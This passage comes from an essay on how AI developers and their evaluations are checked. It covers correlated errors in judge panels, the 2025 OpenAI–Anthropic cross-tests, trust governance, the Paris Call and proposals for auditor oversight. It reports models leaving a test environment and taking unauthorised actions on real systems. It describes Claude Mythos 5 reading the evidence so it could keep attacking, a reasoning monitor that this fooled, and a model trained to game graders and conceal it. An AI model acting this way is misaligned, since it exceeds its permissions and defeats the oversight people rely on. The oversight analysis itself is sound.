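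A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out that simple comparisons can mistake this for bias. Comparing the judge's ranking of an answer with other judges' rankings of it largely solves this problem, but it can't show why the judge disagrees with them. The model may favour its own style, or it may have made a medical mistake in its answer and repeated it when marking. Hiding which model wrote the answer would not help in either case.

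### How much a panel adds

A panel of judges can dilute each member's favouritism, but its members can still be wrong on the same questions. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven companies classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer.

Kohli calculated how many independent judges would provide as much information as the panel. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, the formula is:

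*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. Eighteen equally similar judges would be equivalent to only 2.4, and adding more could never raise the figure above 2.6. The panel was right 72% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions.

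The best single judge was right 71.8% of the time, almost as often as the whole panel, and beat the panel on two other sets of questions. This comparison is slightly unfair to panels, because nobody can know which judge is best without an answer key. A judge picked at random would have been right only about 68% of the time, so the panel was still useful. Some questions were also ambiguous enough that people disagreed about them, and models that agree on an unpopular reading aren't necessarily wrong. But Kohli also found about two effective votes on a different task, in which the judges chose the better of two responses.

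Newer and stronger judges don't seem to have solved the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with Jev, a different kind of judge. On 83 questions that Jev confidently got wrong, the median verdict of three stronger models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek was the same wrong answer 82 times. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also found that panels with models from several families did worse than independent judges would.

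Models from different developers sometimes disagree. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, three models audited the same 300 solutions. Gemini and Claude each flagged about 26% as shortcuts, mostly the same ones, while GPT-5.2 flagged 46%. Much of that difference came from how strictly GPT-5.2 read the rules, so its extra flags don't necessarily mean it can detect faults that the other two can't.

Even limited diversity can help when judges discuss a case. Carro and colleagues showed panels of AI judges a debate and let them confer, after giving some judges on each panel false background beliefs. In three-judge panels of copies of one model, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 19% and 26%. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed seven-judge panels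 from 58% to 64% but did not help panels of copies. Without discussion, enlarging a panel of copies from three to seven judges did not clearly improve its accuracy.

Human judges gained more from independent voting. When Carro and colleagues combined people's votes and gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Discussion after the debate did not raise accuracy further. People may be useful more because their blind spots differ from the models' than because they judge better, but they can read only a sample of the work.

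The experiments on overlapping errors used questions that people had already answered, and Kenton and colleagues used mathematics because they could check the results. For work that nobody can check, a developer has to assume that judges that make different mistakes on easier tasks will also do so on harder ones. The trend that Goel and colleagues found suggests that this assumption could become less safe as models improve.

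## How AI developers are checked from outside

AI developers decide which of their models to test, which judges to use and which results to publish. At the end of 2026 several kinds of outsider check parts of this work, but most of them see only what the developer agrees to show. These are the main arrangements:

| Checker | What it checks | What it can do about a fault |
|---|---|---|
| A rival developer | Released models, as in a 2025 exchange | Publish its findings |
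| UK AI Security Institute | Models that developers let it test | Report |
| METR, a non-profit research group | Anthropic's records of four incidents | Investigate and report |
| European Commission | The most capable models sold in the EU | Demand changes, fine the developer |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Anthropic's directors | Elect and remove a majority of them |
| Anthropic's founders and employees together | The trust | Overrule it |

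Most of these checks are one-way. The exceptions are that two developers test each other, and that Anthropic's founders and trust can each limit the other's power.

### When two rivals tested each other

In summer 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with its own models:

| What OpenAI tested | Result |
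|---|---|
| Obeying the developer when a user asks for something else | Claude did best, slightly ahead of OpenAI's o3 |
| Resisting tricks to get round safeguards | Claude did worse than o3 and o4-mini |
| Not making up facts | Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the time; o3 and o4-mini refused less but made up more |
| Not scheming against the people in charge | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best; Opus 4 and o4-mini did worse |

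Anthropic tested four OpenAI models. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that o3 behaved best, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. Neither company found a model that seemed seriously misaligned.

The exchange was useful partly because two developers with similar models can still catch more problems together if they test for different things. Anthropic's tests, for example, covered whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior", which OpenAI had not made a priority.

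OpenAI and Anthropic each tested only models that the other had already released. OpenAI tested Claude through its public interface, although both companies switched off some safeguards for the tests. By the time the results came out, OpenAI had launched GPT-5. Some of OpenAI's tests replayed conversations that had worked against its own models, so those tests could easily have missed weaknesses specific to Claude. In one test, Claude did as well as o3 only after OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader.

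Testers who can only send a model messages may miss a lot. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to seek high scores from the flawed automatic graders used in training, and to hide that it was doing so. They asked four teams to find the fault. The three teams that could examine the model's inner workings and training data succeeded, and the one that could only talk to it failed. The experiment involved only one planted fault and four teams, but the teams differed in access in the same way that a developer and its rival differ in access to the developer's model.

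OpenAI wrote that standard tools would make later exchanges easier, but the two companies don't seem to have published a second one.

### Would a rival report what it finds?

A company that exposes a competitor's fault may win that competitor's customers, which gives it a stronger motive than most auditors have. But the exposure can also hurt the whole industry by alarming customers or prompting new regulation. Suppose publishing a fault shifts $100 million in sales from one developer to its competitors, split equally, and the alarm costs every developer $30 million. If there is only one competitor, it gains $70 million by publishing. If there are five, each gains $20 million in sales but loses $30 million, so none has a financial reason to publish.

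The tester may also expect the other company to retaliate in the next round. OpenAI and Anthropic published unflattering results about each other in 2025, but they had agreed to do so, and either could have declined. Like any pair of checkers, they could also easily agree to stop.

Some AI developers also own shares in their rivals. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google, which competes with Anthropic, bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares when the company went public in November 2026. Google would now lose money if it exposed a fault serious enough to lower Anthropic's share price.

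### Who reported the 2026 incidents

Government testers don't compete for customers. In 2023 the British government set up what is now the AI Security Institute, which has relied mainly on developers' consent for access to their models. In summer 2026 the institute was one of three organisations that reported AI models acting without permission on real computer systems during cybersecurity tests.

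| What happened | Who made it public | How the model reached the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Several OpenAI models left an isolated test environment | OpenAI, 21 July | They broke out |
| Claude models entered the systems of three organisations | Anthropic, 30 July | Someone had set up the test wrongly |
| Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in a British government test | AI Security Institute, 4 August | The institute had given it access |
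| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered outside systems | Anthropic, September | Someone had set up the test wrongly |

The developers therefore disclosed most of these cases themselves. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) also urged other developers to search their records. The institute is the only outsider in the table, and its report was partly a self-disclosure because it had run the test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) treats the institute's case separately because the internet access was deliberate.

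The fourth case is the best evidence that outside checking adds something. For its July report, Anthropic had used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what the models did. The search missed a set of transcripts. According to Anthropic's September assessment, staff noticed the missing set while gathering material for METR's outside investigation, and found the January 2026 incident in it before METR had reported anything.

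Anthropic also changed its account of the first three cases. In July it had described them as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real, then reran Mythos 5 from points in the transcript. The model mostly kept attacking, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue.

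Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this correction. But the first account of the incidents came from Anthropic itself, which had the most to gain from a mild one, and outsiders could hardly challenge it without the transcripts. Anthropic has since released the Mythos 5 transcript, so other researchers can check that evidence themselves. Its agreement with METR covers further transcripts and lets employees share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides must agree to extend it.

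METR can't read everything either. After finding the fourth case, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. Spending five minutes on each of those would take one person more than 380 working years. Outside investigators must therefore take samples or use AI models, which can be fooled. A new monitor that Anthropic tried out, which reads models' reasoning, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real.

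Outsiders can cause faults as well as find them. The same outside company built the test environments in all four incidents that Anthropic disclosed, and Anthropic has since set requirements for such partners.

### A trust that elects the board

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to stop the pursuit of profit from crowding out the company's public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes the Trust's trustees as having no financial interest in the company. A special share lets them elect and remove a majority of the directors. The trustees resemble Hurwicz's incorruptible intervenors.

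The trustees choose their own successors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) adds that they serve one-year terms and that the agreement governing the trust was still secret in early October 2026, so outsiders could not tell whether other rules limited their choice of successors. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists an empty fifth seat and four trustees: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trustees look like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

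The trust's power also depends on the trustees using it. According to Kingston, the directors they chose became a majority of the board in April 2026, but one of the four resigned in May. As loops points out, the trustees had still not replaced him in October. For about five months, the board had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive the board was supposed to oversee, could break most ties.

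*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They therefore affect how Anthropic trains and tests its models mainly by choosing directors. The directors have a good deal of freedom. Experts told the Associated Press that the company has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026).

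The trustees can be overruled too. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by people who worked on the trust's design, explained that a large enough majority of stockholders could act against the trustees, and that the required majority would grow over time. Since the company went public, its seven founders have held 50.1% of the general vote through a single share. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Public shareholders can do little about this because the founders can outvote all of them.

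This gives Anthropic a small circle of checks, but the people who can overrule the trust work for the company it is supposed to restrain. That may protect Anthropic from foolish or captured trustees, but it also makes the trust weakest when founders and employees agree on something dangerous, such as releasing a model too early to keep up with a competitor. The balance will change if the company that holds the founders' share has fewer than three founders in it for 90 days, because the share then disappears.

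The trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under stock exchange rules, so it does not need an independent committee to nominate directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee.

As a public company, Anthropic must also have an outside firm audit its accounts, and the PCAOB inspects such firms. But nobody has a similar duty to examine Anthropic's safety tests.

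### Promises and laws

On 9 November 2026, governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The text, published by Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits developers to support testing by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistently with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that thinks its current arrangements are appropriate can therefore meet this commitment without changing them.

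The Paris Call declaration has no deadlines. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that it also has no shared limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA says it lacks enforcement power. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google, Meta, the United States or China. Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies as signatories, while the Dutch government lists nine of each.

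In stronger parts of the text, signatories also promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, and to undergo independent evaluation. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, which would let outsiders compare companies. The value of these promises depends on whether governments now write the standards.

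The European Union has gone furthest towards checking AI developers from outside. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate the most capable general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and it has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which Meta refused to sign, sets out one way to comply. Developers who sign it must have qualified outsiders test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a suitable evaluator.

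American states have been more cautious. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required yearly outside audits, but the governor vetoed it. An earlier version of its successor, SB 53, required outside audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety plan that describes how they use outside evaluators, and to report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, also relies on published plans and incident reports. These laws still let a company decline outside checks, but make it harder to hide that it has done so.

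### Licensed auditors and a board above them

In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini (2022) surveyed people who audit algorithms. They recommended mandatory independent audits against clear standards, some form of accreditation for auditors, and publication of the main findings so that other auditors could review them. Publishing the findings would add mutual checking among the auditors.

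In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji, Peggy Xu, Colleen Honigsberg and Daniel Ho studied how audits work in finance, health and environmental regulation, and proposed an oversight board for AI auditors, similar to the PCAOB. They warned that audits alone would achieve little if the institutions around them were badly designed.

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, offered a more commercial version in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Governments would license private regulators, and every AI developer would have to hire one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of meeting goals the government set. But if developers choose their regulators, the regulators may also compete to be lenient, as the pollution auditors in Gujarat seem to have done. The government would have to be good at noticing this and withdrawing licences.

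In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Miles Brundage and colleagues (2026) focus on how much an auditor gets to see. They propose four levels of assurance, from a short audit that largely relies on what the company provides to continuous verification that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. Stating the level publicly would help prevent misunderstandings like the one over Deloitte's review of Andersen.

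A public board could apply other lessons from Gujarat by assigning auditors to developers, paying the auditors from a compulsory fund and having a second team repeat some of the tests. It could also test how well the auditors find problems by giving them models with planted faults, as Marks and colleagues did.

Developers would object that outsiders might leak trade secrets or help thieves steal a model. That risk justifies making auditors work on the company's premises and computers, but not keeping them out. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic is willing to accept embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, even if its competitors don't. Secrecy does more damage when it also covers the findings, because then nobody outside can check the auditors.

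The cost of outside checks is a weaker objection. According to Zinner, Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its sale of shares. The PCAOB's planned 2027 budget, which pays for inspecting the auditors of thousands of companies, is about 0.3% of that.

Skilled people are harder to find. Many of those who can test the most capable models have worked for the companies that build them, own shares in those companies or could earn far more by joining one. Inspectors may be tempted to do favours for a company they hope to join, as in the KPMG leak. A board for AI could make evaluators sell their shares and wait before joining a developer, but strict rules would leave even fewer candidates. Paying evaluators salaries closer to those at AI companies would help with both the shortage and the conflicts of interest, and a board would not need thousands of evaluators because there are only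 a handful of leading developers to inspect.
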